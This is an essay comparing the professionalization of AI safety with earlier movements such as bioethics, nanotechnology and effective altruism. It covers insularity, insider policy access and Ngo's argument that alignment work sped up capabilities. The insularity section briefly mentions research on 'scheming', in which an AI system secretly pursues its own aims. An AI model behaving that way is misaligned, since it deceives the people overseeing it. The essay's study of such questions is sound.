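# Professionalization of earlier advocacy and expert movements as a comparison for AI safety

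## What professionalization means and why AI safety faces it

Professionalization is the shift of work from volunteers, amateurs or founders to paid specialists with training, standards and careers. Medicine and law went through it long ago, and many political and moral causes have since. AI safety, the field that works to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, is going through it now. The field began around 2000 with a few writers and donors, and it now employs researchers, managers and policy staff in companies, nonprofits and government bodies. Seven earlier movements went through a similar change: the atomic scientists who campaigned over the bomb, Cold War arms control, bioethics, environmentalism, AIDS treatment activism, computer hacking and psychoanalysis.

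### The parts of professionalization

Professionalization covers four changes that often happen together: paid staff, credentials, formal organization, and recognition by the state or by employers. A movement can have any one of them without the rest.

Sociologists of protest usually use "professionalization" to refer to paid staff. Kriesi's *The organizational structure of new social movements in a political context* defines it as management by paid staff who make careers out of movement work. Kriesi distinguishes this from formalization, which means adopting membership rules, written statutes, fixed procedures and offices. A hiking club can have a constitution and a treasurer without paying anyone. A movement can also have paid staff but little formal structure. In the 1930s the Louisiana politician Huey Long employed a large national staff to build his Share Our Wealth clubs. According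 to McCarthy and Zald's *The Trend of Social Movements in America* (1973), the clubs charged no dues and claimed between four and seven million members, while Long made all the important decisions himself.

A credential is a degree, examination or licence that lets an employer tell that a stranger is competent. AI safety has thousands of hours of training courses but no licence. Recognition means that governments or employers treat a group's members as the people to consult or hire, and it can come before any credential exists. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) notes that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on extinction risk from AI, became chair of a European Commission working group on its code of practice for AI in October 2024. His standing came from a career in machine learning.

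### Four ideas from sociology

Jurisdiction is a group's recognized right to be the authority on a kind of problem. The term comes from Andrew Abbott, a sociologist who argued in the 1980s that professions compete for problems much as firms compete for markets. A review of his work, *The system of professions*, gives the example of user experience design, a specialty that computer scientists gave up by ignoring it and that information schools now teach.

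AI safety's jurisdiction is unsettled. On the simplest account, any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) calls this account appealing but argues that it clashes with how people in the field talk. Many of them use the name only for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause, which would leave out most research on biased hiring software or wrongful arrests after a faulty face match. Researchers had worked on those harms for years before a community called itself AI safety. Whoever sets the field's boundary also decides who counts as an expert in it.

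Co-optation happens when an institution absorbs its critics by giving them posts, money or access, in a way that softens their opposition. Philip Selznick developed the idea in the 1940s from the case of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development agency that avoided a fight with powerful local farm interests by bringing them into its programs. In return, the agency's farm policy shifted toward what those interests wanted. Activists who use the word as an accusation often leave out this effect on the institution. A critic who takes a post may go quiet, but may also influence the employer.

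Goal displacement happens when keeping an organization alive replaces its original aim. The classic account draws on Max Weber and Robert Michels. Michels was writing about the German Social Democratic Party before the First World War, whose officials had come to care more about preserving the party organization than about revolution. In the general account, as a movement gains money and a place in society, administrators replace its charismatic founders, power becomes concentrated among a few people, and its demands soften until they fit what most people already accept. McCarthy and Zald briefly mention a related case, the American foundation that raised money against polio, which needed new goals to justify its existence after success against the disease. Sociologists call this goal succession. An organization can choose new goals openly, so a change in aims is not necessarily goal displacement.

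McCarthy and Zald introduced the concept of the professional movement organization. Such an organization has full-time leaders, draws much of its money from outside the group it claims to represent, and has few members or members on paper only. It still tries to speak for that group and change policy on its behalf. Earlier theorists described a movement as aggrieved people who band together and supply their own money, labor and leaders. By the early 1970s McCarthy and Zald thought this description was badly out of date, because foundations, churches and affluent sympathizers were paying for activism, and a leader with outside money could replace volunteers with staff chosen for skill and experience.

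McCarthy and Zald's example was Common Cause, a citizens' lobby under John Gardner, a former cabinet secretary. It had about 30 professional staff, 108,000 members paying $15 a year, and seed money from backers who included John D. Rockefeller 3rd and the Ford Motor Company. Members' only serious influence over policy was the ability to withhold their dues. A purer case was a citizens' board of inquiry into hunger. Foundations and a trade union helped finance it, and it won wide press coverage without involving hungry Americans. McCarthy and Zald did not accuse the board of misrepresenting the hungry, but they did repeat the economist Gordon Tullock's cynical argument that an efficient charity spends its money on satisfying its donors. He reasoned that donors cannot see whether their gifts reach the needy, so the charity has to help only enough to stay credible to them. AI safety is an extreme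 case because some of the people it hopes to protect have not been born, so they have no dues to withhold.

According to the same essay, a college graduate who wanted to work full time for social change in the 1930s had to accept something close to poverty. By the 1970s, such a graduate could earn a respectable income doing this work, moving among agencies, foundations and universities while staying loyal to a policy rather than to any one employer.

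None of this makes goal displacement inevitable. Zald and Ash (1966) treated the Weber-Michels account as one case within a broader theory and concluded that neither growing conservatism nor a retreat into self-preservation is an iron law. What happens depends on public sentiment, rival organizations, whether the movement is winning, and how its leaders and factions behave. In *Now We Are Almost Fifty!*, Garner (formerly Ash) and Zald (2012) recall discussing in Zald's 1963 seminar, which led to the paper, how movement organizations could vanish, shrink, grow, split or merge, and how some became more radical or more democratic.

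Kriesi describes four ways an organization can change. It can come to resemble a party or interest group, become a business that sells services, turn inward and become a club, or radicalize. He expects movements that want a specific public result, such as the peace and ecology movements, to become more like interest groups, and movements built around a shared identity to turn inward or commercial. AI safety has features of both types because it aims to prevent a particular disaster and has a social world of its own, so Kriesi's scheme doesn't lead to a single forecast for it.

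### How AI safety became a career

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. According to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, his essays on self-improving machines and his Harry Potter fan fiction drew in many people who now lead the field. Readers gathered on LessWrong, a web forum, and later on a more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. A few academics brought the subject into universities. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published his thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips in 2003, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a research center at Berkeley in 2016. Most of their colleagues still thought the topic very fringe.

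Money came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and that took up AI risk early. Its largest funder in the field is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Another funder, the FTX Future Fund, spent heavily in 2022, then dissolved when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt.

DeepMind and OpenAI also hired safety researchers, offering better pay and more computing power than a university could and, for some years, considerable freedom. From about 2022, as their products began to sell, both companies tightened control over what staff could publish. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests the most advanced models, let researchers work outside the companies, mostly on donors' money. Britain and the United States set up government institutes in 2023. Paul Christiano has worked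 in all three kinds of organization, first at OpenAI, then at the nonprofit he founded, from which METR grew, and later as head of safety at the American institute.

Training programs now supply staff to all these employers. The best known, MATS, pairs beginners with mentors. Applications to it rose about twentyfold in three years.

### The charge of insularity

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began to study AI safety as an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and policy and carry them into government. CITP, the Princeton center where they worked, lists the four activities they examined: online community-building through forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other in all four. For example, someone may arrive through a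 career guide, learn from a forum what the important problems are, and post an answer there that future employers will see. Members call this work "field-building", a term central to UC Santa Cruz's (2025) notice for a talk by Ahmed.

Shazeda Ahmed said in an interview on the philosophy podcast Overthink, *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that recruits came from a few disciplines, chiefly computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics and physics, with some philosophy. They read the same few books. Much of the labor was voluntary, and people built quickly on forum posts that no outside reviewer had checked. Ahmed regards the fear of human extinction as speculative and its spread as hype, and her study appeared in a journal issue critical of the AI industry's power, which Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* discusses. But her account of how the community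 recruits and publishes doesn't depend on these views, and people who take the risks seriously give a similar account.

Transformer, for example, has Coefficient Giving as its main funder. Its article describes researchers, funders and company staff who share offices, houses and sometimes beds in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. METR recruited from the leading AI companies and from effective altruist funding and career organizations. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told the magazine that choosing someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than checking a stranger. When there is no credential to rely on, people hire those they know, so new members tend to resemble existing ones even if no one intends it.

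Critics say that insularity, a group's reliance on its own members for ideas, criticism, money and hiring, harms AI safety research. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, rediscover existing methods because they ignore the established conferences. Another group of researchers compared work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own, with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which hopeful scientists read too much into what their animals did. They worried that a small, overlapping set of authors who all expected very powerful AI soon would favor alarming interpretations. They did not dismiss the risk, but they wanted stricter evidence for it.

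In fairness, the field worked almost alone for close to a decade, so its members could hardly avoid knowing one another, and university scientists also marry each other and favor their own students. Speed also matters when a conference takes three months to publish a paper and new models appear faster than that. But this doesn't address the worry that a mistaken idea can last a long time if everyone who might object has the same friends and depends on the same donors. The small circle also weakens the field politically. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a technical community raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition that could turn public anxiety into political action.

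The obvious remedy is to hire outsiders. An engineer from aviation safety or an official from public health brings other methods and a professional reputation that no AI safety funder controls. They can call an experiment weak without losing their whole social life, and may bring some of the public trust that established professions have earned. AI safety already pays salaries, but much of the money has gone to people already in the field, and salaries alone have not had this effect. The proposal is therefore about whom the field recruits and by what standard.

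Professionalization also risks bringing in people who do not share the early members' motives, which worries founders a great deal. Researchers at testing and forecasting organizations share information freely because they trust one another's motives. A recruit who sees the work as just another job may take what he has learned to a company racing to build more powerful systems. The early members were also willing to take up the problem when it did not help their reputations, and ordinary hiring criteria do not select for that willingness.

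Whether outsiders would correct the field or dilute it is partly a historical question, and the seven older movements offer evidence on three points. The first is whether the founding culture, meaning the beliefs, habits, friendships and style of the people who started the movement, survived the arrival of salaried newcomers, and whether anyone missed it if it didn't. The second is whether members who took posts or grants kept criticizing the institutions that paid them, or whether critics had to work from outside. The third is mission drift, a gradual change in what a movement works for without an open decision to change it. Comparing what a movement asked for in its first years with what its professionals asked for later can reveal this drift, and the next question is who chose the change.

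## The case for professionalizing

Advocates of professionalizing AI safety argue that it would give the field influence that a closed circle of friends cannot have. The argument has four steps: outsiders distrust a closed group; peer review, training and credentials earn trust; officials give access to people they trust; and access leads to policy. Different writers have defended different steps, and some steps have much better evidence than others.

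### Why credentials might earn trust

Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics regarded AI safety with the suspicion they would feel toward "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion." Some of this suspicion comes from where the field publishes. LessWrong carries posts on transhumanism and eugenics alongside technical research. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, warned LessWrong users that unsupported claims on the site lead some established researchers to see them as overconfident beginners. Applicants to the AI Alignment Forum need the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment research is not enough, so outsiders can't learn much from someone's membership.

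In 2023 Krueger also listed the reasons researchers outside universities tend to give for avoiding the usual machine learning conferences and journals. They say they already work with everyone they want to talk to, don't know how to write that kind of paper, or are too busy. Their research may still be good, but a civil servant deciding whether to act on it has little basis for judging its quality.

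Transformer argues that when AI safety dropped the slow procedures of academic science, it also gave up the public trust that comes with them. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, a large majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest. The survey doesn't show that peer review or credentials produce this confidence, and people may instead trust scientists because of vaccines or weather forecasts. Peer review also works badly in computer science. Reviewing is unpaid and hard, and so many reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT that ICML, a major conference, extended its ethics rules to condemn the practice.

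Coefficient Giving funds both Transformer and much of the field that the article criticizes. When it was still called Open Philanthropy, it also produced the most direct attempt to learn from older movements.

### Muehlhauser's case studies

Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) examined how young fields of research and advocacy grew, especially where donors had tried to help them. He chose cases mainly because they resembled AI risk research as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016 and because good histories of them were available. Open Philanthropy expected to apply the lessons first to its AI grants. Choosing cases with good histories probably favors successful fields, since historians rarely write about fields that fail early.

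Muehlhauser studied bioethics fairly thoroughly but called his other investigations "quicker and more impressionistic". He read or skimmed more than 50 books, but he wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement in the United States. He warned that his impressions of the cases other than bioethics were even more likely to be wrong.

His main finding was that donors had already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, and that these methods often work. For academic research, the methods include workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centers. In bioethics, the case he knew best, he estimated that $10–20 million helped a new group of experts take authority over medical ethics from doctors.

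Two of the other cases show how training and credentials can help. In the 1980s, the John A. Hartford Foundation set out to expand geriatrics, the medical care of older people. It paid for centers and researchers, and worked with its grantees to get questions about older patients into medical licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject. By 2012 it had made 560 grants in the field, worth $451 million.

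The other case is law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to analyze legal rules. Henry Manne, its most energetic organizer, ran seminars that taught economics to law professors and federal judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. This is good evidence that training can give a movement access to influential people. But the political scientist Steven Teles, whose history Muehlhauser relies on, thinks the seminars worked because they attracted judges with interesting discussions and did not aim directly at influence.

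None of this evidence compares professional fields with amateur ones. The methods Muehlhauser calls obvious for building an advocacy community include student clubs, local gatherings and popular media, so his finding supports funding a young field more clearly than it supports credentials. American environmentalism grew mostly through small donors and local effort, with a good deal of luck. Neoliberalism, the revival of free-market economics after the 1930s, followed a plan to cultivate academics over decades, but its policies also benefited large companies and rich people, who paid to spread them. Muehlhauser doubted that the same plan would work as well for ideas without such backers. AI safety has rich donors, but restrictions on AI development would cost some of them money.

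### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Muehlhauser's two warning cases, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, are fields that barely grew. Cryonics companies freeze people whom medicine can no longer save, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. They had preserved only about 250 people since the practice began in the 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom. Its advocates had promoted it since the mid-1980s without attracting much money or scientific interest.

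Advocates of both ideas wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged the scientists in the closest existing fields, cryobiologists in one case and chemists in the other. Those scientists resented seeing unproven ideas get more attention than their own research, and some wrongly suspected that the attention had brought in a lot of money. The new fields thus alienated the people they could most easily have recruited.

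Cryobiologists then worked to keep cryonicists out. According to one cryonicist's history, the cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, and changed the rules of their professional societies to block new cryonicist members. The cryobiologists also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. Muehlhauser notes that this author may be biased. He also acknowledges that doubts about whether the technologies could work may fully explain the slow growth.

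Like cryonics, early AI safety recruited through popular writing and irritated specialists in neighboring fields, but it did not stay small. Saphra calls it a "super, super hot topic" among students in university computer science departments. If these habits stunt a field, they did not do so permanently here, probably because AI systems improved so quickly that the subject became hard to dismiss, whereas cryonics had no comparable success.

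### From access to policy

In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht describes how trusted experts used their access to politicians to shape policy. Prominent safety advocates met repeatedly with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. According to Leicht, those meetings led to Britain's AI safety institute and to the Bletchley summit, where governments and companies made their first joint commitments. In 2023 politicians knew they understood little about AI and wanted someone to explain it, and the few people who could do this well were able to include their warnings in the explanation.

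Insiders succeeded elsewhere too. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the insider approach with the transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order. It also reports that safety advocates inside European regulatory bodies championed the testing and transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act. Muehlhauser, who went on to work on Open Philanthropy's AI grants, has since attributed most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people who worked for years mostly out of public view. His examples include export controls on chips, companies' own safety policies and the international network of government safety institutes. He is hardly a neutral judge, since he has funded such work. He also thinks lack of political will is the greatest barrier, and that people who expect disaster should argue for their view loudly.

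These experts' access depended on timing. Leicht argues that by 2025 politicians believed they understood AI, and the experts had political reputations. An aide could find out in one search which side an adviser had taken on SB 1047, a disputed California bill on AI safety. Officials no longer saw the experts as neutral, even though the experts' qualifications had not changed. Credentials are also only one way to get a meeting. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay, reports that industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society did.

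Some campaigners think respectability doesn't address the main problem. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) argues that most politicians have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. He thinks policy organizations worry about respectability because they assume politicians already know the argument and need persuading. If he is right, an unknown campaigner who explains the risk plainly may achieve as much as a professor who hints at it.

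### Leicht's case against a mass movement

Leicht thought the old expert strategy had run its course, but in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) he argued that an organized popular movement would probably do more harm than good.

Part of Leicht's argument is that useful demands have to change as the technology does, because nobody yet knows which policies would make advanced AI safe. A small group of specialists can drop an outdated proposal quickly, whereas a mass movement tends to treat a change of demands as betrayal. His example is a demand to pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which would have been unworkable two years later. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. A fall in the risk of human extinction can't be counted that way, so a movement's leaders would struggle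 to show followers that a new demand was better than the old one.

Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement. To attract enough people, organizers would have to appeal to worries about jobs, inequality or technology companies, and these issues are politically simpler than loss of control over AI. Transformer, by contrast, has since suggested that these everyday concerns may finally get catastrophic risk onto the political agenda.

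Leicht also worries about credibility. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. He thinks public opposition helped because it looked spontaneous, and that politicians would discount it if they learned safety donors had organized it. Protest groups could also embarrass experts who share their funders. Research on other movements suggests that radicals can help moderates when the public sees the two as separate, which is difficult when the same foundations fund both. Leicht prefers narrow organizations with their own constituencies, such as Encode, a youth group that had worked on laws against sexual images of children.

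Replacing volunteers with professional staff would not by itself make safety advice credible to officials. According to Leicht, officials in the Trump administration were already dismissing advice they could trace to major safety funders. Much of that advice came from salaried policy experts. By July 2026 Leicht was warning in *The Flood* that a handful of advocacy groups in Washington had too much control over safety politics. He wanted many competing organizations with different donors and party ties.

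### Whether the original aim survives

Even if professionals earn trust and gain access, the resulting policy may not be what their movement wanted, and it may not last. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act.

The American government's testing center is a harder case because it still exists. It assesses new AI systems on a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, so the public can no longer see what it finds. Two former officials said that its staff had been told to report informally to a White House office, which may have given them more access to the government. Critics fear that the government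 could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring the center more money and attention.

The international network on Muehlhauser's list has changed as well. In December 2025 the UK government announced that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the announcement, the government called public trust in AI vital to its adoption. Advocates of professionalization, by contrast, want the public to trust the people who warn about AI. The new name is weak evidence of a new purpose, though, and the network may still provide the better tests of dangerous abilities that safety researchers had asked for.

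Employment at an AI company can put more direct pressure on research. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers before publication, mostly to check how they would look. Researchers who expected a refusal had little reason to start a project. According to another account from inside the company, claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers. These are former staff's recollections, but they describe researchers with excellent credentials and access to the most advanced models who could not freely publish what they thought important.

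In Muehlhauser's nanotechnology case, the US government largely left Drexler out when it began a national program, and favored more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. That work now makes up most of what people call nanotechnology. The field gained money, university posts and official recognition while setting aside the machines its founder had proposed. If those machines were impossible, the professionals were right to drop them, but their success did little for the people who had started the field to build them.

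## The case that professionalizing costs a movement its purpose

Some people in and around AI safety fear that what happened to Drexler's field is the normal result of professional success. A movement gains salaries, offices and meetings with officials while it gradually stops working for what its founders wanted. This can happen without anyone being corrupt or deciding on the change. Michels's party officials, who came to care most about preserving their organization, are one example. A movement can also lose its purpose while its staff work long hours on a problem that only resembles the original one.

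### Selection, incentive and translation

Hiring and departures change who belongs to a movement. Once an organization has money, it needs accountants, managers and experienced researchers, and it sensibly hires them for skill rather than conviction. Each hire changes the organization only slightly, but the most committed members may dislike the change and leave, and those who remain choose the next recruits. After some years, few people there may still want to pursue the founding aim, even if the organization now has enough influence to do so.

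Incentives affect how people act even when their beliefs have not changed. A specialist's next job, grant or access to data may come from the institutions the movement set out to criticize. Employers rarely need to tell anyone to keep quiet, because staff learn that blunt criticism makes colleagues uncomfortable and find respectable reasons to put it off.

A ministry can't easily budget for preventing human extinction, but it can pay for testing standards. Advocates therefore restate their aim in terms the ministry accepts, which changes the aim itself. People who join later may learn only the restated version, and they could achieve it completely without reducing the original danger.

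Each mechanism should leave different evidence. If selection is at work, later recruits will have different aims from early members. If incentives are at work, the same person will criticize an institution less while working there than before or afterwards. Translation is the likely cause when people still use an old word but apply it to work that its first users would not have recognized.

### Reardon on effective altruism

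Matt Reardon, a former adviser at the effective altruist career service 80,000 Hours, described something close to selection in a 2026 essay. Early effective altruists asked people to fit the movement's ideas into ordinary life, for example by giving away at least a tenth of their income. Once the movement could draw on tens of billions of dollars, it began adjusting its ideas to suit the professionals it wanted to hire. Recruits had to accept an unusual subject, but they did not have to take a giving pledge, become vegan or hold a particular theory of rational choice.

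Reardon thinks a habit of reasoning one step at a time contributed to this. Someone who wants to do the most good works on the most important problem. The work then needs more people, and more people will join if nobody raises moral philosophy with them. Each step is sensible, and eventually an AI safety organization hires a bookkeeper without ever discussing why the future matters.

He nevertheless calls a professional, not very ideological AI safety field "an emphatically worthwhile experiment", because a movement can't wait for everyone to adopt its worldview. He fears that means will replace ends. People who gather money and respect for the sake of a better world may stop asking what a better world would be, assuming they settled that ten years ago. He argues that the collapse of FTX made this more likely. Many effective altruists were ashamed of the name and took refuge in the professional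 field, so few people kept working on the older questions.

Reardon's evidence comes mostly from people he knows. When he asks the leaders he most admires how they began, they usually say that they wanted to do good, read philosophy and worked out their own views. But today's leaders joined when there were few other ways in, so their histories can't show that the newer route produces worse leaders. Reardon also has a stake in the argument, since he is starting a project to revive in-person effective altruist groups.

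Several commenters disputed his explanation. One suggested that effective altruism had suited social conditions that no longer exist, and quoted a passage arguing that a community formed over twenty years cannot grow again in the same form, because its members are older and the circumstances that brought them together have gone. If so, the founding culture would have faded even without professionalization.

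Another commenter, who does not work on AI, blamed the conclusion that AI safety is the answer. The commenter cited Forethought, a research organization that used to fund doctoral students from many fields to study how to do the most good. It now studies the arrival of superintelligent AI, largely through its own staff. The commenter's values had not changed, but effective altruist conferences had become less useful than those in the commenter's own field. People who might correct a mistaken focus on AI therefore had less reason to attend. A movement of unpaid volunteers could make the same choice and lose the same people. If the conclusion about AI is right, the narrower focus may serve the original aim.

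The critic of Forethought also said that funding for other causes had dried up. Another commenter replied that Coefficient Giving had added $175 million for 2026 to an existing $100 million for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. The critic admitted overstating this but still saw fewer fellowships and grants for individuals than five years earlier.

In the same discussion, Reardon complained more specifically about how training programs measure success. Many count the participants who go on to jobs at a short list of approved organizations. He would rather judge a program by whether its members give him good arguments against his own views. Counting jobs is a clear case of translation. The programs began with the open question of how to do the most good, and many now measure job placements, which a funder can count much more easily than good judgment.

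### Ngo on alignment research

In *What just happened?* (2026), a series of posts, former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo argues that the alignment community planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities but mostly did the reverse, as its members joined or funded the companies building the most powerful systems. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, while capabilities research makes them able to do more.

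At OpenAI, Paul Christiano and others proposed ways for people to supervise machines more capable than themselves, but the engineering they did was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. RLHF made language models much better at following instructions. OpenAI researchers also built WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, and some justified it as alignment work because a model that looks things up might be more honest. A member of that team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as WebGPT without the web. ChatGPT then brought many billions of dollars into AI.

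Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and persuaded his new colleagues to take language models seriously. He helped start DeepMind's first large language model and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, announced in its first paper that it would train an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo points out that the company first had to build the assistant it proposed to align. Once "helpful" counted as part of alignment, almost any improvement to the product could count as alignment too.

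Christiano has argued that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT's success, because ordinary training on good example conversations would have had much the same effect. Ngo responds by citing OpenAI's results, in which human raters preferred a model trained with RLHF to a model more than a hundred times larger trained without it. The researcher Beth Barnes notes that this comparison probably overstates RLHF's benefit, because the smaller model had learned from the same raters' preferences.

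Researchers also defended faster progress with an argument about "overhangs". If companies held back while computer chips kept improving, someone could later combine better methods with far more computing power and cause a sudden jump, so it might be safer to advance early and gradually. Ngo objects that different people used this argument for different inputs, including algorithms, investment and public awareness. Each assumed that something else would still limit progress, but together they left very little that could limit it.

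This history fits translation well. Ngo concludes that "alignment research" has become too corrupted a term to rally around. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) describes a milder version. In 2016 Christiano argued that researchers should study how to align powerful AI built with familiar methods, since it might arrive before they understood intelligence any more deeply. His approach more or less became the field's standard, even among people who had forgotten the argument for it.

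Selection, in which organizations hire people who are indifferent to the cause, fits the history badly, because Christiano and Shane Legg were both early believers. Christiano had been active on LessWrong since 2010 and was doing alignment research by 2013. Legg had given talks about the danger of AI before he co-founded DeepMind, where he started both the safety team and a secretive team to work toward general AI.

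Ngo's best evidence about incentives is his own behavior. He found that he had voted strongly against a post criticizing the community's silence about AI companies years earlier, probably because he feared the post would alienate OpenAI. When he reread it, he was horrified at how sycophantic he had been. He also could not find any public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while working there. Ngo thinks such people avoided unwelcome conclusions about powerful colleagues, and that arguments about distant consequences gave them plenty of ways to do so. He doesn't think they generally lied about their motives.

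A commenter from ACS, an alignment group in Prague, told Ngo that in early 2023 the group discussed several easy ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their thoughts. It left these ideas unpublished and worked on theory. The commenter said the group got almost no credit for this restraint and had trouble keeping people and raising money. A group that published the same ideas would probably have grown. Such selection among organizations can change a field even if no individual changes their mind.

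The commenter also pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for his integrity, got much of his audience because he had worked at OpenAI before he left and spoke out. Someone who had refused to join OpenAI might have deserved more credit but received less attention.

### The replies to Ngo

Wei Dai, an early LessWrong member, replied that Ngo was too generous to the founders. MIRI had planned for a small team, possibly with a single philosopher, to build a self-improving friendly AI. Dai argued that more money from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have funded that attempt. On this view, the field's strategy was poor before professionals or large donors had much influence on it.

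Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai relied on statements from around 2013, the absence of any clear retraction, and what a former MIRI researcher had told him. Ngo's stronger answer was that MIRI's plan would have failed harmlessly, because it began with theory and a team stuck on the theory would not have built anything dangerous. This does distinguish the plan from training ever larger models, but it only supports starting with theory, not the judgment that a tiny group could finish the plan.

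Another reader offered a simpler explanation for the bad ratio of capabilities to alignment progress, that capabilities were easier to advance, especially when AI systems were weak. Warning people that general AI was possible would also inspire some of them to build it. The ratio therefore doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. To prove that, Ngo would have to describe a feasible course that would have done better. Staying out of the companies might have produced less alignment research without slowing them much. Some readers also thought it good that a company worried about losing control of AI was among the leaders.

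Ngo argues that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals should not hold great power, and that a community should hold them to account. He is less firm about whether faster progress was bad for the world, which he does not claim to know. Both demands are reasonable even if capabilities were always going to advance faster. But they make his history weaker evidence about professionalization, since founders and volunteers can also pursue bad plans without admitting it.

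### Plain speech about extinction

Alfour complains that respectable policy organizations are reluctant to tell politicians plainly about the risk of extinction. The complaint describes people who still hold the original aim but put it in other terms. An expert who talks to a minister about testing standards may be as afraid of extinction as ever, but the minister, and perhaps the expert's own junior staff, will hear only about the standards.

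However, respectable people can speak plainly. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) at MIRI write that they expect building superintelligence with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. They also quote a one-sentence public statement that lists the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living AI scientists.

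MIRI's argument has also reached politics despite its bluntness. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), an anniversary post about the book of that name, the book became an instant bestseller and a congressman held it up in the chambers of Congress. This supports Alfour's view that the subject is not too strange for politicians, but it is only evidence of attention. Leicht's insiders could still point to institutes and rules that their quieter approach had helped create.

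Company insiders have also spoken up. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview recorded after Christiano joined OpenAI's board, Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He says that companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. His statements don't fit a simple theory that insiders say only what their incentives favor. But Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and runs his own research center, so his livelihood depends less on OpenAI than an ordinary employee's does.

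evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted for the public a warning first written for colleagues at Anthropic. The warning is about future models, and it comes with praise for how well aligned current ones are. Staff may find it easier to say that the technology is dangerous than to say that their employer should stop building it. Ngo complains that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned when the company began to push the frontier of AI, although public resignations are a crude measure, since employees can object privately or leave without giving a reason.

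### Other causes of drift

Anyone who blames professionalization for a movement's loss of purpose has to show that growth, money or the founders' own errors would not have caused the same loss. For example, a movement that grows tenfold will take in less committed people even if it is still run by volunteers.

Funding is harder to separate from professionalization, because it pays for the professionals. Ngo reports that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. The next year it gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million, and OpenAI $30 million in return for a board seat. He attributes the pattern to the funder's respect for prestigious institutions. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, instead blames the funder's beliefs about how soon powerful AI would come and how likely it was to end in disaster, though he asks others to check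 this account. If he is right, a donor with different beliefs could have paid for an equally professional field that kept MIRI's priorities.

Some aims also change because people honestly change their minds. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a program director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Another researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quit his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. They may be wrong, but someone who demands less because he sees less danger has not lost sight of his purpose. Garriga-Alonso also acted against his career interest in having a problem to work on.

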